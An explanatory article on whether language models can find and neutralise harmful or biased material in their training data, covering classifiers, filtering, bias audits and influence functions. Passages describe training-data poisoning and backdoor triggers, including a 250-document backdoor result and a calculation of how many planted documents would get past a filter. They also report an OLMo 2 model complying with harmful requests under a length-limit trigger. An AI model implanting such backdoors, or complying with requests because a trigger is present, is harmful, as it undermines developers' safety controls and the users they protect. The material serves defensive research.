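# Whether a large language model can reliably locate and avoid biased or harmful triggers in its own training data

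## What the claim says and what would count as reliable

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text using a very large collection of writing. Such collections contain slurs, stereotypes, dangerous instructions and falsehoods, and models learn habits from them that their developers did not want. One hopeful claim is that, given enough data, an LLM can itself locate the biased or harmful material in its training and avoid the effects.

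Developers usually train an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text containing trillions of tokens. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a much smaller set of examples of how it should behave, such as pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Both stages store what the network learns in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output.

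Fine-tuning can teach a model harmful behavior that nobody intended. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refuses certain harmful requests but complies with them about 7% of the time when the user adds an innocent condition such as "no more than 50 words". They traced this to fine-tuning pairs in which the answer that complied was wrongly labeled as the better one.

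People who say that a model can avoid "harmful triggers in its training data" usually mean bad text that the model read. In security research, a trigger is an input, such as a phrase or a topic, that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise does not show. From here on, "trigger" has only the security sense, and "harmful example" means a training text or response that teaches a biased or dangerous behaviour. In OLMo 2, the mislabelled pairs are the harmful examples and the length limit is the trigger. A search for offensive text might find the pairs, but it would miss "no more than 50 words" because that phrase is not offensive. A backdoor is a learned rule by which a trigger produces an otherwise hidden behaviour, and poisoning is placing examples in the training data on purpose to implant a behaviour.

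### Recognising harm and tracing it

The easier version of the claim to defend is that a model trained on enough text, including harmful text, learns to recognize harm in a passage it is given. There is decent evidence for this. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models with more toxic text in their pretraining data became better at classifying toxic content, and that their internal representation of toxicity was less entangled with other features. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) had already shown that models can check their own outputs for an undesirable attribute given only a verbal description of it.

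Neither result shows that a model can reliably avoid biased or harmful triggers, which is the second half of the claim. Models trained on more toxic text also produced more of it until researchers applied detoxification techniques, which worked better on these models than on the others. The 2021 method compares a word's usual probability with its probability when the prompt openly encourages the bad behaviour, and uses the comparison to make biased text less likely. It reduced bias but did not eliminate it.

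In a more ambitious version of the claim, a model with access to its training data can find the harmful material in it and trace which of that material shaped the model's own behaviour. This requires more than good judgement about text, because a vile document may have had no effect on the model, and a bland one may have taught it something bad in combination with others. In the strongest version, a model trained on enough data can recognise harmful material, identify the part that influenced it, and cancel that influence without outside help.

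### Why training leaves no index

It is tempting to think that a model must know what it learned from, since it went through every document. The mechanics of training give no support to this. At each step the training program takes a batch of text and measures the model's prediction error on it, the loss L. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for every weight how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and it moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest form,

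new weights = old weights − η × gradient of L on this batch,

where η is a small step size. The update contains no field for the name of the document. The next batch then changes the same weights again. The finished weights are the starting values plus the sum of all these small changes, and a sum does not reveal its terms.

A model also lacks room for a full record of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only store them. GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per weight. For comparison, the paper mentions a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the estimate holds at that size, which is an extrapolation, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. A document of 1,500 tokens would get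 about three bits, which is too few to give each document a unique number.

Models do memorise some passages, though. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the data, and the length of the prompt used to extract it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting the same two books nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model.

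A model that recites a passage was not necessarily trained on it, because a capable model can complete a predictable sentence that was not in its training data. Researchers therefore have to compare its performance on training text with its performance on similar text from outside the training set. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using Wikipedia passages and a large OLMo 2 model. When prompted for the next ten tokens, the model reproduced passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from within it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing.

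It is hard to determine from a finished model even whether a given text was in its training set. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) calibrated one of the strongest known tests using 128 comparison models trained on different subsets of the data. They scored the test by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random outside text, so 0.5 is chance. For models of up to a billion weights trained under ordinary conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. An average document leaves little detectable trace in the model, and a membership test does not measure how the document affected the model's behaviour.

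Developers can train a model to name its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) describe LLMs as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they know. They wrote a unique identifier into every document, continued pretraining on the result, and then fine-tuned the model to give the identifier along with its answer. This worked reasonably well on a corpus of invented biographies, where each fact appeared in one original document. It is an exception to the rule that models keep no index, but the identifiers had to be there from the start of the continued pretraining, and citing the document that contains a fact is much easier than finding the documents behind a prejudice. Ordinary training doesn't push models towards this skill, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) states that "nothing in training selects for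 accurate self-models".

Where an index of training text exists, engineers built it outside the model. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) sorted the 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training text so that a program can look up any phrase of an answer and, in about 4.5 seconds, display the documents that contain it. They warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer. Exact matching is also fragile. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, in tests, OLMoTrace often lost the source of longer pieces of code after variables were renamed.

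### Five tasks

The claim runs together at least five tasks. The table applies each to the OLMo 2 case.

| Task | What it means for OLMo 2 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise harmful text | See that the preferred answer in a fine-tuning pair is dangerous | The text itself, in the prompt |
| Trace a behaviour to examples (data attribution) | Rank the fine-tuning pairs by how much each taught the model to comply under a length limit | The training data, and usually the weights |
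| Find the carrier inside the model (localisation) | Identify the parts of the network that link the length limit to compliance | Weights and activations |
| Name an unknown trigger | Discover, with no hint, that a length limit switches the behaviour on | Many test questions, or a view of the model's internals |
| Avoid the effect | Refuse the request with or without the length limit | An instruction, a change to the model, or new training |

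Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the other. Developers who know the trigger can train the model to refuse dangerous requests that contain it without ever learning which training pairs caused the problem. A model could also judge every mislabelled pair correctly when it reads them one at a time, yet still comply with the next dangerous request that includes a length limit, because judging a text in the prompt and answering a user are different uses of the same weights.

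### Who has access to what

What an investigator can find out about a model depends on their access to it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access, of which three matter most here. With black-box access, an investigator can only send the model prompts and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights, the internal computations and the ability to fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the model was developed, including its training data. Training data needs a separate category because white-box access typically excludes it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Many companies publish a model's weights but keep the text it was trained on private.

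The model is in a weaker position than an auditor because, in ordinary use, it only receives and produces text. It cannot open its weights file or search its training data unless someone connects it to a tool that can. If a user asks about its biases, the answer is a self-report, and the user has only black-box evidence for it. So when a study reports that a model's harmful examples were found, it matters who found them and what tools and access they had. Very often they were found by researchers who had access to both the weights and the data.

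More access to a model does not automatically produce better answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM investigator on 56 other models in which the researchers had implanted hidden behaviours. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with plain conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box tool that generated many varied openings of text for the target model to continue.

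### Looking inside a model

White-box methods mostly work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Activations differ with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Much research rests on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, that is, to a vector. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis; the strong form adds that any activation is a combination of a few such concept vectors. A common way to obtain a direction is subtraction. For the OLMo 2 case, researchers could average the activations over answers that comply and subtract the average over answers that refuse:

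v = mean(activations, complying) − mean(activations, refusing).

Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text, so that a becomes a + αv. If compliance rises with α, the direction has some causal effect on the behaviour.

A linear probe, by contrast, reads a model's activations without changing them. It is a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, such as the probability that the current request is dangerous. Researchers fit it on labeled examples. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes probes as testing what information is present in the activations. Information can be present without the model using it. For example, OLMo 2 might clearly represent a request as dangerous while complying with it.

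Both techniques require the researcher to know in advance which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not. An SAE is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

with a penalty that keeps nearly all of the coefficients f at zero for any one input. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives the hope behind the method: a sufficiently sparse code should split activations into features that each have a single meaning a person can understand. People then inspect the texts on which a feature is active and try to name it. This is attractive for harms nobody has thought of yet, but SAE features have not consistently outperformed simple linear methods in probing tests, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* notes.

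### What reliable would mean

Recall is the share of harmful items that a method finds, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are harmful. Both matter in judging a method, especially when harmful items are rare. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 900 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so its recall is 90% but its precision is only about 8%. A developer who deletes everything it flags loses about eleven harmless documents for each harmful one removed.

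Low precision is a current problem in data attribution. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) tested attribution methods on toxic and biased training examples mixed with safety-aligned ones, which developers add to make a model behave well. The methods selected a substantial fraction of the safety-aligned examples by mistake, and deleting those could make a model worse.

Measuring precision and recall requires knowing which items are harmful. Tracing also requires knowing whether an example contributed to a particular behaviour, which the label "harmful" doesn't show. The retraining test checks this directly. Researchers remove or change the examples that a method identifies, retrain the model, and measure whether the behaviour weakens. For comparison, they should also retrain the model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed. A positive result shows that the identified examples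 mattered as a group, though some of them may not have contributed. A negative result is harder to interpret, because similar examples that the method missed may have sustained the behaviour.

The test is expensive, and outsiders cannot run it on most models because it requires the training data, the training code and a saved copy of the model from before the stage in question. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo 2 because they knew of no other recent, competitive family of open models whose developers release all of this.

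Finally, a method must work on cases it was not built for. Because nobody has a complete list of the harmful examples in a natural training set, researchers often implant a behaviour themselves and check whether a method finds it. The way they implant it can make it easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described a hidden behaviour and others on example conversations that displayed it. Among models given the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, white-box tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviour came from documents, but made almost no difference when it came from conversations, where success was about 34% with or without them. On models given the tougher training, tools that had helped with easier targets often made the investigator do worse. Success on implanted behaviours is therefore weak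 evidence about a case like OLMo 2, where nobody had implanted anything and the trigger was a remark about length.

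## Recognising harmful text by reading it

The closest published precursor to the claim dates from 2021. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Timo Schick, Sahana Udupa and Hinrich Schütze argued that a model should be able to avoid a bias in its training text if someone tells it which bias is unwanted and it can notice the bias when it occurs. They tested noticing and avoiding separately, and gave the models no access to their training data in either test.

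### Asking a yes-or-no question

To test the noticing, the researchers put a text in quotation marks, asked the model whether it contained a given attribute, such as a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the score is 0.75. The model gets no training for this task, but the researchers used 2,000 labelled examples to choose the score above which a text counts as having the attribute.

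GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generated the test sentences. For each of six attributes, the researchers took the 10,000 sentences that Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated most likely to have the attribute and the 10,000 it rated least likely. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, did no better than chance on any attribute. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and T5, a model from another family with 11 billion weights, reached 87.3%.

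Recognition therefore improved a lot with model size. However, the test favoured clear cases because it drew on the two ends of the scale, and its correct answers came from Perspective API, whose toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings in an earlier comparison. Dropping the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt sharply reduced accuracy for almost all the models. The experiment compared models of different sizes without varying the amount of harmful text in their training, so it did not test the "enough data" part of the claim.

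### Using the answer to change the output

Self-debiasing applies the same knowledge while the model is writing. Before each new word, the model processes the text x twice, once as it stands and once after a sentence announcing that the text contains the unwanted attribute. The announcement makes words that fit the attribute more likely. For each candidate word w, the method computes

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | announcement + x).

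If Δ is zero or positive, the word keeps its probability. If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the probability by e^(λΔ), where the constant λ sets how strongly the method suppresses the word. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.10 after the announcement, so Δ = −0.08. Before rescaling, its probability drops to about 0.009 with λ = 10 and to about 0.0004 with λ = 50.

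The method encourages the bad behaviour and then subtracts it, rather than telling the model not to be racist, for two main reasons. Models of the time handled negation poorly, and a sentence saying that the following text is *not* racist suggests that the text has something to do with racism.

They tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 1,225 prompts known to draw toxic text from many models. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

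| Setting | Continuations with an unwanted attribute (average of six) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Ban on 403 words | 27.2% | not measured |

Human raters judged continuations of 100 of the prompts. They found unwanted attributes about half as often as Perspective API did, but their ratings confirmed the drop, from 25.2% to 12.7% at λ = 100. At the mildest setting, the method did about as well as a crude list of banned words.

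Results on stereotypes were less consistent. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in how stereotyped they are and counted how often a model preferred the more stereotyped one, with 50% as the ideal. For RoBERTa, a model trained partly on loosely filtered web text, the overall figure fell from 65.5% to 58.8%. On pairs about sexual orientation, the method made all three tested models worse, and one rose from 67.9% to 77.4%. The researchers suggest that their wording was a poor fit for these pairs because both sentences in a pair can be discriminatory.

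In all these tests, a person named the attribute. The method has nothing to subtract for a bias nobody has thought of, and it does not show where in the training data a bias came from.

Plain instructions have since had mixed results too. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, researchers told a one-billion-weight model to keep its output respectful and free of stereotypes. Its toxicity score fell from 41.4 to 32.1 out of 100 on one set of prompts, but only from 31.2 to 31.0 on another. The model was small and had no chat training, so the result may not carry over to large commercial models.

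### Classifiers and rubrics

Most practical systems classify the text instead of asking the model about itself. Some use a classifier, a smaller network trained on texts that people or other models have labelled, which needs little enough compute to run over a whole training set. Others give a language model a written list of harm categories, called a rubric, and ask which of them a text falls under. Xiao and Aranguri compared a language-model judge with their own tracing method on the OLMo 2 data.

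Companies also fine-tune language models to judge text, and call them guardrail models. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on about 308,000 sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Llama-Guard, from Meta, has 14 categories based on the company's usage policy. MD-Judge has 66 categories, and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has an extra label for controversial cases. All three have about 8 billion weights.

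Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with each other, but Llama-Guard reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. The models mostly flagged different kinds of harm. Among sentences that had passed four common training-data filters, about two thirds of Llama-Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the portrayal of groups. This casts doubt on the idea that a model can recognise harmful text just by having enough data. Somebody has to write the rubric, and models of the same size disagree considerably when different people wrote their rubrics.

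### Does more toxic training text help?

Of the three models in the stereotype test, RoBERTa gained the most from self-debiasing and had probably trained on the most biased text. The 2021 researchers guessed that this exposure had helped it recognise bias. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested that idea in a controlled experiment.

The researchers pretrained copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4, a collection of web text already filtered for toxicity. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising their share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%, and trained on each mixture twice. They then trained a linear probe on each attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) to tell toxic from harmless text.

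Probe accuracy averaged only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none. More heads also separated the two kinds of text well, which was more useful than the small average gain because the researchers steered only 30 of the best heads.

They explain this by what they call entanglement. Let vᵢ be the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. Its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

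which is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other concept's direction and 1 if it coincides with one of them or points exactly the opposite way. A network with more concepts than dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in training was badly entangled, and its entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a cleaned training set, its direction may similarly overlap with harmless concepts, and steering against it would damage those as well. For OLMo-1B the evidence is less direct, since it comes from probe accuracies and the effects of steering.

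Steering had large effects. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Pretraining data | No intervention | Instruction in the prompt | Weak steering | Strong steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

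Weak steering cost almost nothing in the quality of ordinary text prediction. Strong steering cost more, especially on the model with toxic data.

A model does seem to need a fair amount of toxic text to form a clear concept of toxicity. But under steering, toxicity rose again once 4chan made up more than 10% of the data, although it stayed below that of the steered clean model. The improvement also depended on researchers who had labelled toxic texts, found the right attention heads and changed the activations. It is hard to say how much of the effect came from toxicity itself, because 4chan also differs from C4 in slang, subject matter and format.

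Removing toxic text involves the same trade-off. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a filter that removed about 9% of the Pile, a large public training set, reduced measures of the model's toxic output by about 18% on average, and its ability to identify toxicity by only about 1%. A developer who mainly wants less toxic output might accept that loss.

### Filtering before training

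Filtering is the most direct way to act on a judgement about training text, and the best results so far concern dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon by filtering its training data. As a safe proxy for this knowledge, they used related facts that are harmless in themselves.

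Their pipeline has two stages. They first gave Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, 24,453 papers on the unwanted subject and had it extract key terms. A program then searched every training document for these terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed because they contained fewer than two. The rest could go to a classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, that sorted them by meaning rather than vocabulary. The pipeline used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A language model therefore helped to locate unwanted material in a training set, but people chose the subject and supplied the papers, and the training set was for a different model.

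The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. In one version, they removed every pretraining document that contained two or more key terms, and used the classifier only in a shorter final stage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the unwanted subject fell from 43.0% to 34.0%, where guessing gives 25%. On a harder format, in which the model could not compare the answer options, it fell from 36.3% to 26.8%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, at 44.8% against 44.9%. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than earlier defences withstood. They could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the relevant facts.

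Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. GPT-2 shows why this could matter. Its developers trained it on English documents, but some contained stray French phrases, and it picked up basic French. A filter that works on whole documents must either leave such phrases in or discard a lot of good text with them.

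Rathi and Radford treated medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They labelled individual tokens and either excluded the medical ones from the training loss or replaced them with a placeholder. With replacement, their largest model was as bad at medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 7,000 times less computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent reduction was about 30 times. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

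They also looked at the worry that a model must know harmful material to refuse it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which seems at first to contradict the 4chan experiment.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative way to reconcile such findings. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, comes from a small set of documents, and a model that has not trained on them cannot easily reconstruct it. A propensity, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, needs no special facts, and removing the worst examples may mostly leave the model without a clear concept to be steered away from. This fits their own tests, in which models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)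 likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Social bias looks much more like a propensity than a piece of knowledge, so the successes with biology and medicine are weak evidence that filtering would remove it.

In practice, developers often use simpler methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data from a new model's pretraining text, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining uses simple rules that remove only a small amount of harmful content, and harmful examples remain even in collections selected for educational value.

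### What filters remove by mistake

Filters also remove text that people would want to keep, and this affects some groups more than others. Stranisci and colleagues describe earlier research on this problem, including a 2021 study in which Dodge and colleagues found that blocklists of sexual words suppress harmless writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators. Other studies found that hate-speech classifiers reproduce the stereotypes of the people who labelled their training data, and that harm detectors mistake reclaimed slurs for abuse and do worst on gender-queer dialect, which is used by people they are supposed to protect.

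Their own audit measures mentions of groups rather than dialect. It covers four filters: a list of slurs, a list of sexual vocabulary, and two trained classifiers. The sexual vocabulary list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people against 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, and 61.4% of mentions of women against 47.3% of mentions of men. Every sentence in this comparison had already set off at least one of the four filters, so only the gaps between groups are informative, and the percentages are not rates for the web as a whole.

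The guardrail models had similar gaps. Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of the transgender mentions and 21.5% of the cisgender ones. It flagged 95.9% of the mentions of Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. A rate that high could mean that a single kind of web page supplied most of the examples. These gaps did not appear in every system. The list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people, and the two classifiers rarely flagged the Central American sentences.

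Two students then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged, including one about how doctors examine a wart, which a toxicity classifier had marked as harmful. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the remaining 11.5% is not an estimate of the filters' precision on ordinary web text. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgements.

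The same four filters also miss hostile text. MD-Judge found 2,948 sentences with toxic content or demeaning portrayals that none of them had flagged. Some of these may be MD-Judge's own errors, but the researchers also report that the filters often failed to flag explicit hate speech.

### When harmful documents are rare

Take again a million documents of which 1,000 are harmful, and suppose that the detector now finds 95% of them while still flagging 1% of the harmless ones:

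- harmful documents flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- harmless documents flagged: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- total flagged: 10,940, of which 8.7% are harmful
- harmful documents missed: 50

The higher recall has barely improved precision, which was about 8% when the detector found 90% of the harmful documents. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, because the detector would then flag 1,949 documents, almost half of them harmful.

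One option is to run a second filter on whatever the first one flags. In the biology experiment, filtering by key terms alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. When O'Brien and colleagues also required a classifier score of at least 0.5, the share dropped to 0.94%. However, a second filter only helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with the crude list of sexual vocabulary at a kappa of about 0.5, so they might well repeat many of its errors.

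How much the 50 missed documents matter depends on what they contain. A few leftover papers may not be enough for a model to learn virology. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well if developers set it to flag generously and train the language model with enough computation. Missed documents matter more for poisoning, because an attacker needs so few.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every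 model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found that whether a poisoning attack succeeds depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents. They saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German and with one, added in fine-tuning, that makes it comply with harmful requests. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison, but Souly and colleagues found no sign that more data dilutes the poison. However, their largest model is small by current standards, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

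The 13-billion-weight model was trained on 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and a detector that misses 50 harmful ones per million would miss 13,000, about fifty times the 250 needed for the backdoor. Scattered hateful pages do not form a backdoor because they share no trigger. But an attacker can plant documents that do share one, and an attacker who expects a filter to catch 95% of them could place 5,000 and have about 250 get through.

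That calculation assumes that the filter is designed to detect the right kind of text. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag random tokens, though a filter for text quality might. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines what happens to text planted on other people's websites during the full process of web crawling, text extraction and filtering. In its training experiments, poison affected the models' output even when it looked like natural content, which is harder to filter than the formats used in earlier work. Some harmful examples are even harder to filter because they would look harmless to any human or machine reader.

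## Tracing a behaviour to training examples with gradients

Reading the training data will not reveal a harmful example that looks harmless to every reader. Investigators can instead start from one of the model's outputs and ask how it would have changed if a particular training example had been absent. Retraining the model without that example would answer this directly, but testing every example this way requires a separate training run for each, which is infeasible for billions of documents.

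Influence functions use the trained model to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Frank Hampel developed them for statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Computing them requires the model's weights and training data, so they are a tool for researchers rather than something a model uses unaided.

### Deriving the influence function

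The derivation, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out for language models, begins with a model whose weights θ* minimise the average loss J over N training examples. Give one example z a small extra weight ε in that average. The best weights now depend on ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

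∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term becomes H times dθ*/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second becomes ∇L(z, θ*). Rearranging gives the movement of the weights:

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

To get from the weights to an output, choose a quantity f that measures the output, usually the model's loss on it, and apply the chain rule:

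influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The factor on the right is the training gradient. Training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction. The factor on the left is the test gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each weight. The Hessian between them measures curvature, or how steeply the training loss rises as the weights leave the minimum. The rest of the training data limits how far the weights move in directions of high curvature, so the inverse Hessian reduces the effect of z in those directions.

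A negative score means that extra weight on z lowers the loss on the output, so z made the output more likely. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, which reverses the sign of the change in loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines the score by removal and therefore drops the minus sign.

A model with two weights shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose its Hessian H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the test gradient is (2, 1), and we compare two training examples.

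| Example | Training gradient | Plain dot product with the test gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2×2 + 1×0 = 4 | −(2×2/4 + 1×0/1) = −1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2×0 + 1×2 = 2 | −(2×0/4 + 1×2/1) = −2 |

The plain dot product ranks A first, but B has twice the influence. Extra weight ε on A moves the first model weight by only −ε/2, because the curvature there is 4. The same extra weight on B moves the second model weight by −2ε. The output is more sensitive to the first model weight, but not enough to offset its smaller movement.

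### Making it affordable

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which is too large for any computer to store or invert. Investigators usually study a few outputs and many training examples, so they save some computation by multiplying each output's gradient by the inverse Hessian once, then taking the dot product of the result with each training gradient. They still need to approximate the Hessian.

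Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and adds a small constant to make the matrix invertible. It then treats the layers of the network as unrelated. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming activations are independent of the gradients at the layer's output, which splits one huge matrix into two small ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 16 million each. A final step remeasures the curvature along each main direction from data, to correct part of the error from the independence assumption.

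EK-FAC thus ignores interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers and analysed only the layers that process each token separately. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out attention did not substantially worsen the estimates, though the model tested had only about 1.6 million weights.

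Other methods simplify further:

- TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses no Hessian at all. It takes the dot product of the training and test gradients at several saved checkpoints from training, multiplies each by the step size at the time, and adds them up. With the gradients in the example above, it would put A first. It also needs the checkpoints, which developers often do not release.
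- TRAK, by Sung Min Park and colleagues (2023), compresses every gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection and estimates curvature in the smaller space. Compression loses detail, and the method treats the model as if its output were a linear function of its weights near their final values. TrackStar, a later method for pretraining data, also compresses gradients and scales them to equal length, so that a few unusually large ones do not dominate the ranking.
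- LESS, by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues (2024), picks fine-tuning examples that should help with a target task. It skips the Hessian but adjusts the gradients in the way Adam, a common training algorithm, does. Its purpose was to select data for future training rather than to explain past behaviour, although Xiao and Aranguri also tried it on OLMo 2.

### A local answer to a larger question

The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of weights. But for a language model, many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Grosse and colleagues accept this objection and reinterpret the score as an estimate of what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit z slightly better, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or moving its weights far.

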